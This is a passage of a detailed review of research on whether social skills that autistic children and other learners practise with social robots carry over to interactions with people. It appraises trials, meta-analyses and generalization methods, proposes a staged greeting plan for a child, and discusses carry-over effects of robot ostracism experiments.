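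## Whether social skills trained with a robot appear with people

A young man might tell an android everything about his last job and still freeze in front of an employer. Researchers who want to know whether the practice helped have to choose whom to test him with, where, and how long afterwards. Their options, from the weakest evidence of transfer to the strongest, are roughly these:

1. Performance with the robot. The girl answers its hello every time.
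2. Performance with the trainer. She greets the therapist who sat beside the robot and is waiting for a hello.
3. Performance with a stranger. A researcher who took no part in the sessions plays with her and counts how often she responds.
4. Conduct in daily life. She greets the new classmate in the playground, where no researcher has arranged anything.
5. Conduct months later. She still greets people the following term, long after the robot has gone.

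Who rates the child's behaviour also matters. Researchers can seldom follow a child around a playground, so they usually ask parents about daily life, and parents know whether their child trained with a robot. Blind raters, who don't know this, mostly see the child for an hour or so in a clinic. The measures closest to ordinary life are therefore often the most easily biased by the rater's hopes. A result is most convincing when both parents and blind raters report it.

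Parents' expectations can also bias a trial's results, even when the person collecting the data does not know which children worked with the robot. Mengoni and colleagues planned to randomly assign 40 autistic children to six weekly sessions of games, either with a therapist and Kaspar or with a therapist alone. A research assistant who did not know the groups would collect the results 10 and 22 weeks after the first assessment. But the main measures were questionnaires for parents, who would know their child's group and could watch the sessions through a one-way mirror. This was a feasibility study, meant to find out whether a larger trial was practical rather than whether Kaspar works.

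### Tests with a person soon after training

Most of the encouraging results come from tests with a person shortly after training. In Hirokazu Kumazaki's study of joint attention, autistic children did a looking task with either a person or CommU, a robot with large movable eyes. According to *Assessing the Potential of Robotics Technology for Enhancing Educational for Children*, those who had practised with the robot then did better on the task with people. This is transfer from a robot to a person, but a very near form of it, because the task stayed the same.

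Wing-Chee So and colleagues in Hong Kong have had robots demonstrate social behaviour for children to copy. In one of their trials, 23 autistic children either did nine weeks of role-play with the robot NAO or were put on a waiting list. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Social and Psychological Enhancement of Students* reports that the role-play made children respond better when someone drew their attention to something, and draw attention to things more often themselves. Comparison with a waiting list controls for the children growing older, but not for the extra hours of adult attention during training.

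A later trial by the same researchers, *Comparing the effectiveness of robot-based to human-based intervention in improving joint attention*, dealt with that problem. Over three weeks, 38 children aged 6 to 9 watched short plays in which either two robots or two people demonstrated eye contact and followed each other's gaze. So and colleagues reported gains for the children who watched robots but not for those who watched people. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one group's gains can be statistically significant and the other's not, even when the two groups differ very little.

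Scassellati and colleagues used a more demanding test after their month of robot games at home. The children, aged 6 to 12, had an early version of Jibo, a 12-inch tabletop robot with animated eyes, which ran without help from the researchers. On four occasions a researcher played with each child without the robot and slipped in six prompts, such as looking at something, calling the child's name or giving an opening for a greeting. Nine children had usable results:

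| When the researcher tested the children | Average score |
|---|---|
| 30 days before the robot arrived | 16.9 |
| First day with the robot | 15.7 |
| Last day with the robot | 20.9 |
| 30 days after the robot left | 18.2 |

The children's average score rose significantly during the month of training, but the gain that remained a month later was not statistically significant. The size of the gain also depends on the starting point, because the average had fallen by 1.2 points in the month before the robot arrived, perhaps by chance. Measured from the earliest test, the children had gained 4.0 points by the end of training, and only 1.3 of those points remained a month later.

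The study had no comparison group, so the children might have improved because they got used to the test, although they had not improved between the first test and the second. The children with lower non-verbal ability gained most, but they also had the most room to improve. This is fair evidence of a real gain with someone other than the trainer, but the study had only nine children and the gain may have lasted only a few weeks.

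The caregivers also reported gains in daily life, which the researcher's test did not cover. On a five-point scale, their average rating for how often the child started communicating with other people rose from 3.0 on the first day to 3.9 on the last, and eye contact with other people rose from 3.1 to 3.8. But the caregivers were not neutral observers, because they had attended the sessions and filled in the survey straight after each one.

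### Robot training compared with training by a person

A clinic short of therapists may be satisfied if a robot does as well as a person. *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials comparing robot-assisted with conventional therapy, which are among the most rigorous in the field. In the first, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 years had 12 sessions in a clinic. In the second, 63 slightly older children had five sessions with simpler, portable equipment suited to schools and homes. The two therapies had equivalent outcomes in both trials, and in the first the children were more engaged when the robot took part.

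The first was an equivalence trial, in which researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then check whether the results rule it out. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can easily happen when a trial has too few children. *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity* cautions that equivalence is not superiority. Equivalence also doesn't show how much children use what they learn from either treatment with their classmates. If they rarely do so after conventional therapy, a robot that matches it has the same shortcoming.

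MedPath's *DREAM Project Trial*, a copy of the first trial's registration, lists ratings of imitation as the main outcome. Imitation helps children learn other social skills, but a child who copies a wave when an adult asks may not wave at anyone else. Byford reports in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* that a human therapist supervised the sessions, so the robot did not save much of the therapist's time.

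Smaller comparisons have mostly found little difference between training with a robot and training with a person. *Examining joint attention with the use of humanoid robots* describes five children who had about eight sessions with a robot and eight with a person. They did about equally well with both, but the robot had to give more prompts. Another small study offers modest evidence that a taught skill can carry over to people. A NAO robot or a human trainer taught six Dutch boys aged 8 to 12 to ask questions. The boys asked a human assessor more questions afterwards, whichever trainer they had, and still did two weeks later.

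*Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* (Robinson, Cottier and Kavanagh, 2019) describes a trial in which Sudha Srinivasan and colleagues gave 36 American autistic children 32 sessions over eight weeks. A third played copying games with robots, a third sang and moved to music with people, and the rest did schoolwork and crafts at a table. During the sessions, the robot group spoke to the people in the room of their own accord less than either of the other groups did. They looked at people less than the music group did, but more than the tabletop group. They also showed less pleasure in the robots as the weeks went by. These observations were made during the sessions, so they do not test transfer, but a child who talks less to people during training gets less practice at it.

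The most favourable recent comparison is a trial by Chung, Sin and Chow (2025), in *Effectiveness of robotic intervention on improving social development and participation*. Autistic children had 12 weekly sessions with NAO, a comparable programme with a human therapist, or neither. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children* that the robot group improved more than both other groups in communication and two-way social interaction. The measures included parents' ratings and the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), in which a trained examiner plays and talks with the child and scores the child's behaviour. An examiner's score is better evidence than a count of correct answers to a robot. But one trial in which the robot did better does not outweigh two in which it did equally well, particularly as the programmes differed.

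Researchers in Genoa tested whether a robot can improve theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. They used iCub, a child-sized humanoid. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Simulating social cognition*, shows that they planned to compare training with iCub to both usual therapy and training by a person. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Tools* reports that training with iCub improved theory of mind, while training with the much simpler robot Cozmo did not. However, someone can reason well about other people in a test without using that ability at home.

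### When parents, teachers and blind raters disagree

A Dutch trial measured outcomes more thoroughly than most, with ratings from home, school and blinded assessors and a follow-up three months after treatment. *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism* (van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues, 2021) compared three treatments in 73 autistic children aged 3 to 8. One group had pivotal response treatment, in which adults follow the child's interests and respond to any attempt to communicate with a natural reward, such as the toy the child asked for. A second group had the same treatment, with the NAO robot taking part in the first 15 minutes of each parent–child session. The third had the clinic's usual care.

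The two groups that received the new treatment had 20 weekly sessions, 14 of them for parent and child together. Each child in the robot group spent at most three and a half hours with NAO over nearly five months. The therapist controlled the robot, and the parent watched and then practised the same techniques with the child.

Right after treatment, neither parents nor teachers reported a reliable difference in social skills between children treated with the robot, children given the same treatment without it, and children given usual care. Three months later, half of the children in the robot group had improved by more than a quarter on the parents' questionnaire, compared with 12 per cent of those treated without the robot and 20 per cent of those given usual care. Teachers still reported no reliable difference.

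The blind raters also disagreed. Psychiatrists judged that 71 per cent of the robot group were much better overall at follow-up, compared with 48 and 45 per cent of the other groups, but with so few children, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. On the ADOS, 64 per cent of the robot group had moved to a milder category by the end of treatment, compared with 14 and 22 per cent of the other groups. That difference was reliable, but parents saw no difference between the groups at that point.

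One explanation is that the robot produced a small improvement that grew. A child who speaks up slightly more gets more replies, and so more practice, until the parents notice some months later. The delay also counts against enthusiasm about the robot as the explanation, because enthusiasm should have been greatest while the child was still seeing it. Another explanation is that the researchers used many measures and some showed improvement by chance.

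Only one therapist learned to use the robot: van den Berk-Smeekens, joint first author of the study. The robot group may have done better because of that therapist's skill or enthusiasm rather than the robot. Better coaching of parents is a less likely explanation, because at the end parents in the robot group applied the techniques correctly only 20 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for parents in the group without the robot.

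Of these raters, only the teachers regularly saw the child with classmates. Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues suggest that the teachers' ratings may not have been sensitive enough, and note that the school received only two sessions of guidance. Both explanations are plausible, but parents' ratings alone do not show that the children behaved differently at school.

Parents do not always report that a robot helped, though. Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen (2025), in *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot dog-assisted*, compared five sessions with a therapy dog, five similar sessions with a robot dog, and no treatment. The 65 children were aged 7 to 16 and had autism or Down syndrome, and their parents filled in the questionnaires. According to *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*, the children who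 met the live dog gained more in emotional attunement and regulation than either other group. Some children nevertheless responded strongly to the robot, which the group average does not show.

### Job interviews and other people's points of view

Older learners have had training closer to the situations they will face in daily life. In *Social skills training using multiple humanoid robots*, Takata, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2023) worked with 14 autistic people with an average age of nearly 18. They attended five sessions of about an hour, usually two weeks apart. In each session, two participants watched an android and the small robot CommU act out social situations, such as comforting someone in distress. A third robot, Sota, asked them what each character felt and what it should have done. The participants then operated the android and CommU themselves, each playing a character from the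 same script.

Two raters scored how well the participants understood other people in everyday situations, on eight items, each rated from 1 to 7. For instance, the average score for understanding another person's feelings rose from 3.4 before the training to 5.0 two weeks after it. The participants' own answers to a standard empathy questionnaire hardly changed; the total was 12.9 before and 13.0 after.

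Takata and colleagues write that all eight items improved, but the score for not criticising others without considering their perspective fell from 4.4 to 3.5. If a high score was good on that item, as on the other seven, the participants got worse at it. The raters may have scored it in reverse, in which case all eight items did improve. Agreement between the two raters was only moderate.

The study also had no comparison group, because Japan was under a state of emergency during the pandemic. The participants met the raters seven times and discussed similar questions each time, so they may have learned what a good answer sounds like. Their unchanged empathy scores fit that explanation, but could also mean that people can learn to take someone's perspective without feeling more sympathy. The study suggests that the participants learned to talk about other people's viewpoints, but it is much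 weaker evidence that they treated anyone differently.

The same caution applies to job interviews. Takata and colleagues, who include Kumazaki, say that the skills taught in two earlier android interview programmes led by Kumazaki carried over to daily life. They also call their own results "generalizable to real-world settings", but leave observing any change in real situations to later research. An interview with an unfamiliar human interviewer, scored by someone who does not know how the candidate trained, would be a better test. Job offers would be better still, although they depend on much besides how well someone interviews.

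### The trials taken together

Single trials are small, so pooling them can give a more precise estimate. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (2026) pooled five randomised trials of social and communication skills, with a total of 151 autistic children. On average, the children who trained with robots did 0.45 standard deviations better than the comparison groups, which would be a useful gain if real. But the margin of error ran from −0.52 to 1.42, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or some harm.

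The results also varied greatly from trial to trial. The analysis predicts an effect between −1.66 and 2.56 in a new trial of the same kind, a range too wide to guide a clinic's decisions. Kumazaki's joint-attention study and a trial in which So and colleagues used NAO to teach gestures both favoured the robot by more than one standard deviation. But a trial led by Holeva found no reliable difference on an autism rating scale, because children improved about equally with and without the robot. Yun and colleagues found similar gains in eye contact with a robot and with a therapist.

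Part of this variation comes from what the researchers measured. The results of the five trials came from a parents' questionnaire, an autism rating scale, and counts of eye contact, gestures and joint attention. These measures are at quite different levels of the ranking at the start of this section. Robots may be good at teaching a specific act such as pointing but make little difference to a child's social life. If so, an average of the two effects would not accurately describe either.

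Another meta-analysis, by Wang and colleagues in 2025, was much more positive. Behaviorist Book Club's *The Effects of Robots on Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* reports that it found a large benefit across 14 studies with 408 children. But some of those studies only compared children with their own earlier performance, and the analysis counted any social, language or play skill that the robots tried to teach. Both choices tend to produce larger effects, and neither helps establish whether the children used the skills with anyone new.

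Counting successful studies would be even more misleading, because a researcher who measures ten things will often find one that improved. *Information and communication technologies-based interventions for children with autism spectrum conditions* reports that 12 of 14 randomised trials found significant improvements, though six of the 14 used tablets or computers rather than robots. Robinson and colleagues reviewed 27 robot trials and found that every paper reported something positive, but most also had measures that showed no difference or favoured the alternative.

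Few studies lasted long enough to test whether changes persist. *Human–robot interaction for social skill development in children with ASD* (Raptopoulou, Komnidis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 32 studies published between 2010 and 2018. Half gave children four sessions or fewer, and nearly two thirds had fewer than 12 autistic participants. Only six of Robinson's 27 trials had any follow-up, usually after three or four weeks and never after more than 12. The Dutch trial's three months is therefore long for this field, though shorter than a school term.

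### Children who kept or lost their robot

The trial by Meng and colleagues approached the problem from the other end, by taking the robot away. Its 40 autistic children, aged 5 to 9, already had Qrobot at home, where they used it for conversation, quizzes, stories and picture games about emotions. Half of the families, chosen at random, carried on as usual for eight weeks. The others put the robot out of sight and out of reach. Nineteen children who kept it and 18 who lost it had results at the end:

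| Measure and who supplied it | Kept the robot: start and week 8 | Lost the robot: start and week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Social motivation (guardian) | 35.1, 30.2 | 32.8, 41.2 |
| Empathy (guardian) | 37.4, 34.9 | 34.8, 40.6 |
| Reading emotions from eyes, out of 28 (child's test) | 13.8, 13.3 | 13.8, 16.6 |
| Anxiety (guardian) | 37.8, 32.6 | 40.4, 40.2 |
| Anxiety and depression (child's own answers) | 64.0, 40.2 | 69.2, 68.8 |

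Higher scores are better on the first three measures and worse on the last two. So the children who lost the robot became more interested in people and better at reading emotions, while those who kept it became calmer. One guardian said from the third week her son brought picture books to his parents and sometimes tried to join other children at the playground. Another child covered her mother with a blanket and told her to rest.

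Meng and colleagues conclude that children's enjoyment of a robot does not show that they will transfer anything from it. The children who kept Qrobot rated it 98 out of 100 for ease of use, so awkwardness or frustration does not explain why they fell behind.

But the trial tested continued access to a robot, not the transfer of a trained skill. Families kept using a commercial product as they pleased. The children had no set skill to learn and no programme to follow, and nobody checked whether they used anything learned from the robot when they were with people. The results therefore don't show whether a therapist's planned programme would fail in the same way.

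Another difficulty is that every child had already had a robot. The same results could reflect transfer if the picture games had taught some children to recognise sadness and they began using this skill with their parents once the robot was removed. Alternatively, the robot might have been hindering the children, or removing it might have helped for some unrelated reason. A third group that had never owned a robot would have helped to separate these explanations.

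The most obvious unrelated reason is the extra attention many parents gave once the robot was gone. Guardians who knew it was gone may also have looked harder for signs of sociability. The emotion test is less open to this bias because researchers scored the child's answers as right or wrong, and its results also favoured removal. However, the test uses pictures of eyes, so it does not measure how a child treats a person. The children also took it three times, although this was true of both groups.

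At the start of the study, the children who lost the robot had had their autism diagnosis for about 21 months on average, compared with 15 for the others, so they may already have had more help. Adjusting for this difference changed the results little, but such adjustments are not very reliable with 37 children.

The scores of the children who *kept* the robot are also puzzling. Little should have changed for them, yet their anxiety scores fell by more than a third and their social motivation dropped by about five points. Perhaps their families used the robot more once they knew they were keeping it for a study. Meng and colleagues had no usage logs to check this. They had only guardians' reports, and 16 of the 19 guardians said the child used the robot daily or nearly so.

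At the end, the groups differed in social motivation by 1.75 standard deviations, far more than the average effect of deliberate training in the 2026 meta-analysis. Putting away a desktop penguin robot seems unlikely to have such a large effect alone. More likely, the robot's absence, the parents' extra attention and their hopeful ratings all contributed. The trial is good evidence that a popular robot's presence alone does not make children more sociable, but weaker evidence that it makes them less sociable.

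### How far the results apply to other people

Almost all of these learners were autistic, but they do not represent autistic people in general. Scassellati, van den Berk-Smeekens and Takata all required an IQ, or a non-verbal equivalent, of at least 70, which excludes many autistic people with an intellectual disability. Van den Berk-Smeekens's Dutch trial also required children to speak at least single words, and 61 of its 73 children were boys. Robots might be especially suitable for children who do not speak, since a robot can teach with gaze and gesture alone, but these trials do not show this.

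Adults have been studied even less. Robinson and colleagues found no randomised trial with adolescents or young adults in any area of health by late 2018. Ramnauth's dissertation, *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Regulation Therapy* (2025), describes its robots as the first made specifically for autistic adults. Kumazaki had already used androids with autistic adults, but these were general-purpose machines adapted to the task.

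It is hard to guess whether people who are not autistic would benefit more or less than autistic people. Takata and colleagues note that autistic people generally find it difficult to use a newly learned skill in everyday settings. If so, a shy child who is not autistic might find it easier to use a greeting learned from a robot on the playground. But she may also have less need of a simplified partner, and may already know how to say hello but be afraid to. She would then need practice at facing that fear, whereas most of the trials with children taught skills such as joint attention.

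The closest thing to a test with non-autistic learners in Robinson's review is a study of a language class by Minoo Alemi and Ali Meghdari. They studied 46 Iranian girls aged 12 and 13 who were beginning English, some taught by a teacher with a robot assistant and some by a teacher alone. After ten hours of lessons, the girls taught with the robot were less anxious about the class. This is encouraging because anxiety about speaking is a common reason for not speaking, but the trial did not measure how much English the girls later spoke to people outside the class.

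## Whether transfer depends on the robot or on the programme around it

Nearly all the learners in these trials, apart from the children with Qrobot, had a programme as well as a robot. Researchers or therapists chose the exercises, the prompts and rewards, and the people who took part. So if the girl greets her classmate after a month of practice, the robot may have contributed little, and the same programme might have worked with a therapist, a puppet or an older cousin.

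Ordinary therapy gives this view some support. Autistic children often learn a social skill with a human therapist but don't use it with other people, so a partner's likeness to a person is not enough to ensure transfer.

Trevor Stokes and Donald Baer's *An Implicit Technology of Generalization* (1977) reviewed studies in which therapists had changed someone's behaviour, and asked whether the change had spread to other people, places and times. Many researchers had simply trained a skill and then checked whether it spread, which Stokes and Baer called "train and hope". Stokes later wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that such spread does not always happen by itself and that therapists often have to build it into the treatment.

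### Stokes and Baer's methods

One method is to train with several examples. Stokes, Baer and a colleague had earlier taught four children in an institution to wave in greeting. When only one person trained them, the children usually did not wave to other staff. After a second person trained them too, they waved to many staff who had taken no part in the training. A second partner may therefore help the girl more than another month with the same robot.

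Robot programmes have tended to vary the scene more than the partner. The short plays that So and colleagues used to teach joint attention were set in a toy shop, a park, a home and other places, and Takata and colleagues prepared 50 different exercises. Neither team compared many scenes with few, so we don't know how much the variety helped.

Training can also be loose, meaning the trainer deliberately varies unimportant details. The robot might say "hi", "morning" or just the girl's name, from her left or her right, after one second or five. The therapist would accept a wave as readily as a "hello". Without this variation, she may learn to answer only one voice after one set pause.

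Another method is to bring cues from the playground into the practice room, such as her school bag, a recording of children shouting or, best of all, another child. Thorndike's idea of shared elements leads to the same advice. In *Examining joint attention with the use of humanoid robots*, Kajopoulos and colleagues gave seven autistic children six sessions with CuDDler, a robot that directed their attention by turning its head. Two or three days later, the children responded better than before when a human experimenter directed their attention. The skill may have carried over because people turn their heads too, but the study had no comparison group.

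Stokes and Baer also advised teaching behaviour that everyday life rewards. For example, a classmate may answer a hello or offer a turn on the swing. Robots make it tempting to use stronger rewards. Kostrubiec and Kruck (2020), in *Collaborative Research Project*, tested lessons in making requests and taking turns with 20 autistic children, and found that the children reacted more positively to the robot's sensory rewards than to praise from people. Such rewards may get a child started, but a child who says hello only to set off a light or a tune has no reason to say it to a classmate, who offers neither.

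Finally, she can remind herself what to do. She might learn to think "look, then say hi" before she answers the robot, and do the same when a classmate sits down. She can use this cue anywhere, provided she remembers to.

Stokes and Baer drew on studies without robots, so it is a reasonable guess that their methods would also work with robots. How easily a therapist can use those methods also depends on whether the child practises with a robot or a person. Researchers value robots for repeating a cue identically, which may help a child at the start but is the opposite of loose training, where the cues vary.

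### The same training from a robot and from a person

If transfer depends on the programme, the same training should work about equally well whether a robot or a person delivers it. Daniel David and colleagues' study of joint attention seems to fit, because its five children did about equally well with each. But, as *Examining joint attention with the use of humanoid robots* points out, the researchers did not test the children after the training had ended. The study therefore does not compare what the children learned from each partner.

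The five children also needed more prompts from the robot than from the person, and two single-session experiments had the same result. This matters later in a programme because a child who relies on more prompts has to learn to manage without more of them.

So and colleagues came closer to changing only the partner, since their robots and human actors performed the same plays. The partner did seem to matter, because a direct comparison showed that the two groups had changed differently, with gains only in the group that watched robots. A person tested the children, using a different set of toys each time, and tested them again a month after training.

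However, *Comparing the effectiveness of robot-based to human-based intervention in improving joint attention* also reports that the robot sessions followed the prescribed procedure 97 per cent of the time and the human sessions only 80 per cent. The children who watched people needed more prompts, 2.8 on average compared with 1.7 for those who watched robots. They may have learned less because they were taught by people rather than robots, or because their lessons were less consistent, in which case better-rehearsed actors might have done as well as the robots.

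Van Der Steen and colleagues compared similar sessions with a therapy dog and a robot dog, and the sessions with the therapy dog had better results. These two trials are evidence that the kind of partner makes a difference, though their results differ on which kind is better.

Some comparisons differ in too many ways to isolate the robot's effect. *Enhancing Communication in Minimally Verbal Autistic Children* reports that, in a study of 37 children, more improved over 12 sessions with NAO than with classical rehabilitation. Unless the two treatments had the same content, the difference could come from the exercises rather than the robot. In *Psychological perspectives on robotic assisted pivotal response treatment in autism*, a robot or an instructor led the same kind of treatment, but the researchers considered the children's preferences when forming the groups. Children who like robots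 might do better with one than other children would.

### What equal results imply

In the study of five children, each child worked with both the robot and a person, so anything a child learned from the person could also help with the robot. The two would then look equally effective even if the person had done most of the teaching.

Equal results also don't show that either treatment worked. *DREAM Lite* (Mazel and Matu, 2021) describes a trial of portable robot equipment in ten schools and other institutions in Cluj-Napoca, Romania. Children in the robot group had three training sessions of about half an hour each, between two assessments. The comparison group had two weeks of their usual special education while they waited for the robot. This was probably the second of the two trials that David and colleagues published in 2025, in which robot therapy and "standard treatment" had equivalent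 outcomes. If so, about an hour and a half with the robot had no detectable effect compared with the children's usual schooling.

Equal results are more informative when both groups have clearly improved and the tester is a person. Unlike the robot group, children who trained with a person have practised with a partner much like the tester. If the robot group does just as well, the robot's differences from people hardly hindered the children, or its appeal made up for those differences.

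When both groups in a trial follow the same programme, we can't tell whether the programme caused any transfer. To test that, researchers would have to keep the robot and change the programme. Some children could practise one fixed greeting with the robot, while others spent the same number of hours on varied greetings and then moved on to people. If two more groups followed these programmes with a therapist instead of the robot, researchers could measure the effects of the partner and the programme separately.

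For now, we can only compare separate studies. Zheng and colleagues had NAO direct 23 autistic children aged 1 to 3 to a screen by looking, pointing and saying "Look over there!" Children who had this training did not reliably do better than those without it. In Kumazaki's more successful study, CommU talked with the children first. So and colleagues suggest that the children in Zheng's study may not have understood why the robot wanted them to look. If so, transfer depended on the programme. But cognitive ability could also explain the difference, since it was normal among the children in Kumazaki's study, while those in Zheng's had IQs of around 60.

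### Parents, brothers and sisters

Parents can keep practising with a child long after a therapist's sessions end. In Srinivasan's trial of music and robot games, families were due to hold 16 of the 32 sessions at home. *The Effects of Rhythm and Robotic Interventions on the Imitation/Praxis, Interpersonal Synchrony* reports that the researchers gave them manuals, supplies and in-person training. A second adult joined the trainer's sessions as the child's "buddy" and showed the child what to do. But all three groups had these arrangements, so the trial can't show what the parents or the buddy added. The Dutch trial has the same limitation, because parents took part whether or not the robot was used.

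Meng and colleagues cite reviews arguing that parents can take part in robot training and may improve its results. This is plausible, since a parent is there to prompt a child when she meets a neighbour or a shopkeeper. Taking part also adds work for parents who often already report a good deal of stress.

In three-way play, the robot directs the child to another person. Huskens and colleagues tried this in the Netherlands with three autistic children, each paired with a brother or sister. A trainer controlled a NAO robot, which told one child to be the guide and the other to be the builder. The guide had the instructions for a LEGO model and the builder had the bricks, so they needed each other to finish it. The robot prompted them to work together and rewarded them when they did.

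In *Computer- and Robot-Assisted Therapies to Aid Social and Intellectual Functioning of Children*, DiPietro, Kelemen and colleagues (2019) found that autistic children did not reliably start more interactions, respond more or play together more after five weekly half-hour sessions. The study included only three pairs of siblings, so it could have missed a useful effect. The autistic children also enjoyed the sessions with the robot less than those without it, while their siblings had the opposite preference. A robot is unlikely to make company more attractive to a child who would rather not have it there.

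Taheri and colleagues had more encouraging results with three pairs of autistic boys, who played imitation and pointing games with a robot and with each other, a parent or a therapist. DiPietro and colleagues report that the pairs talked significantly more afterwards. But the programme included so many games that the researchers couldn't tell which had helped, or whether the robot had.

Some designers want a robot to start conversations between family members, a role Meng and colleagues call a "conversational catalyst". It might ask the girl what happened at school and then suggest that she tell her father. This directly addresses the fear of displacement, but so far it is mainly a design aim. Testing it would mean checking whether she and her father still talk more once the robot has gone.

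### Taking the robot away

Meng and colleagues recommend that designers plan from the start how a child will stop using the robot. Their trial did not test a gradual exit, because the families put Qrobot away all at once.

So and colleagues' nine-week role-play programme came closer to a planned move from robot to human partners. A child watched two robots perform a play, acted one part opposite a robot, swapped parts, and then acted both parts with a human experimenter. *Information and communication technologies-based interventions for children with autism spectrum conditions* reports that the researchers measured the gains in joint attention a month after the last session, and that parents also saw milder social difficulties. But the trial tested only the whole programme, so the practice with a person may have produced the gains on its own.

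Gradual withdrawal lets children keep the robot until they can manage without it, but it also gives them longer to become attached. To find out whether gradual or sudden withdrawal is better, researchers would have to compare the two in children who had reached the same stage.

### A plan for the girl

A therapist who used these methods would introduce people early and have the robot do less at each step. How often the girl performs the skill and how much prompting she needs can help the therapist decide when to move her to the next step. *Human-mediated Large Language Models for Robotic Intervention in Children with Autism* (2024) describes a study that judged robot therapy by these measures, and contrasts them with the usual measures of gaze, communication and emotion.

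The therapist should also check for transfer during the programme. Luiselli, Colozzi and colleagues (1978), in *Training and Generalization of a Greeting Exchange*, taught a child with an intellectual disability four responses and tested each one, once the child had learned it, in a place where they had done no training. Similarly, someone new could walk in and say hello to the girl at the end of each step.

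| Step | What happens | When she moves on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. School, no robot | An observer records ten chances to greet a classmate | She takes three or fewer; if she takes most of them, she doesn't need the robot | Trials commonly test children before training |
| 2. Robot with prompts | The robot says hello and waits; if she doesn't answer, it waves, and then the therapist whispers the answer | She answers 8 out of 10 without prompts in two sessions running | Tested for joint attention, in small studies |
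| 3. Robot with variations | The robot changes its words, timing and position, and sometimes only looks at her | She greets it 8 times out of 10, including in ways it has not tried before | Recommended; tested only within larger programmes |
| 4. Robot and parent | The robot suggests greeting a parent, who answers and starts a game she likes | She greets the parent 8 times out of 10 before the robot suggests it | Three-way play tested in very small studies, with mixed results |
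| 5. People, robot switched off | Two unfamiliar adults and then a child come in; she uses "look, then say hi" | She greets 4 out of 5 newcomers without help | Practice with a person tested only within a larger programme; self-prompting recommended |
| 6. School, no robot | A classmate who knows the plan says hello each morning, then others who don't know it | She greets someone on 4 days out of 5 with no adult prompting her | Recommended |
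| 7. A month later, no robot | The observer repeats step 1 | Training ends if she takes at least 7 chances out of 10; if not, she returns to step 6 | A few trials include a follow-up, but rarely at school |

The thresholds are arbitrary, and nobody has tested this sequence as a whole. The therapist should be ready to change the order. If the girl answers the robot every time but ignores the person who walks in after step 2, more robot practice is unlikely to help, and her parent should join right away. If she greets that person without help, she can go straight to step 5.

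She might have done as well at step 7 with only her parent and the therapist, so success there wouldn't show that she needed the robot. A clinic with many such children could test this by randomly assigning some of them to follow the same plan with a person in the robot's place.

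## Whether untrained conduct carries over from robots to people

A girl whom a robot is teaching to say hello may also notice that it looks at her brother more often than at her. Nobody planned to teach her this, so tests of how well she greets people will probably miss any effect it has on how she treats them.

To show that conduct carries over, researchers have to observe how people who have spent time with a robot treat someone when no robot is there. A robot can change how people treat each other while it is in the room, as a dog or a television can, without changing how they behave once they leave.

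### Left out by two robots

Erel, Carsenti and Zuckerman (2022) based the exclusion experiment in *A Carryover Effect in HRI* (human–robot interaction) on Cyberball, a game in which psychologists make someone feel left out by having the other players stop throwing them the ball. According to NoCamels' *Friend or Foe* (2023), each participant sat at a table with two robots and pressed a button to roll a ball to one of them. The robots played fairly with some participants, passing them the ball a third of the time. Others got it only 10 per cent of the time and spent most of the game watching. They would say, "I could leave and nobody would notice."

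Each participant then took a chair into a room where a person was waiting to interview them. Participants the robots had excluded sat right next to the interviewer, while those who had played a fair game sat across from the interviewer. The excluded participants were also more willing to fill in a questionnaire afterwards.

The robots were not humanoid. Erel, Cohen and colleagues (2021) had already found in *Excluded by Robots* that people felt "rejected", "ignored" and "meaningless" when robots with no humanoid features left them out of the game. Carry-over therefore does not require a robot that looks like a person. It may still require people to see some agency in the robot, since people usually feel snubbed only by someone who chose not to throw them the ball. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that a timer decides where the ball goes.

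The result is good evidence that an experience with robots can affect a later meeting with a person. But it gives little support to the schema view, because the excluded participants had not practised anything. The robots treated them coldly, and they responded by moving closer to the next person they met. If they had copied the robots, they would have kept their distance. They more likely moved closer because the game had left them wanting company.

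The result might even fit the displacement view, because people sat further from the interviewer after a satisfying game with robots. Erel and colleagues compared only exclusion with inclusion, so we can't be sure which changed people's behaviour. However, people usually sit opposite an interviewer, which suggests that exclusion made them sit closer.

Erel and colleagues describe both changes as prosocial, meaning that they benefit other people, which seems too favourable. Filling in a questionnaire helps a researcher, but someone who badly wants to be accepted may also agree to things they would be wiser to refuse.

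Children may react in a similar way just from watching. In *The Effects of Observing Robotic Ostracism on Children's Prosociality and Basic Needs* (Correia, Neto and colleagues, 2024), 52 children aged 5 to 10 watched two robots play the ball game with another child. Those who saw the robots leave the child out reported less sense of belonging and control than those who saw a fair game, and behaved more prosocially afterwards. But they sat or stood no closer to others, although closeness was one of the two things that had changed among the adults. They may have been kinder because they felt sorry for the other child rather than because they felt left out themselves. The Interactive Technologies Institute's *Robotic ostracism and children* (2024) adds that the children were still keen to play with the robots that had excluded the other child.

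In another experiment from Erel's laboratory, described by NoCamels, people spent two minutes alone with a robot, telling it their plans for the future. For one group, the robot leaned towards them, looked at them and nodded. For the other, it looked at the wall, and some of those participants couldn't carry on talking. Afterwards, people in the first group were more interested in trying unfamiliar fruit, buying unusual furniture and talking to unfamiliar people. As described, the experiment had no group that talked to nobody, so the difference could come from the robot's attention to the first group, its inattention to the second, or both. These were also stated interests, and it is much easier to say that one would like to meet a stranger than to do it.

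All these encounters were short, and most participants had probably never met such a robot before. Erel, Vázquez and colleagues (2024) propose in *RoSI* that a robot influences people more when it exceeds their expectations, and a robot that deliberately leaves someone out may well do that. They expect the influence to become more ordinary as people get used to the robot. If so, a robot that has been in the girl's home for a year should affect her less than these robots affected strangers in a few minutes. But they illustrated their model with five published studies, and it has not yet predicted a result in advance.

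### While the robot is still in the room

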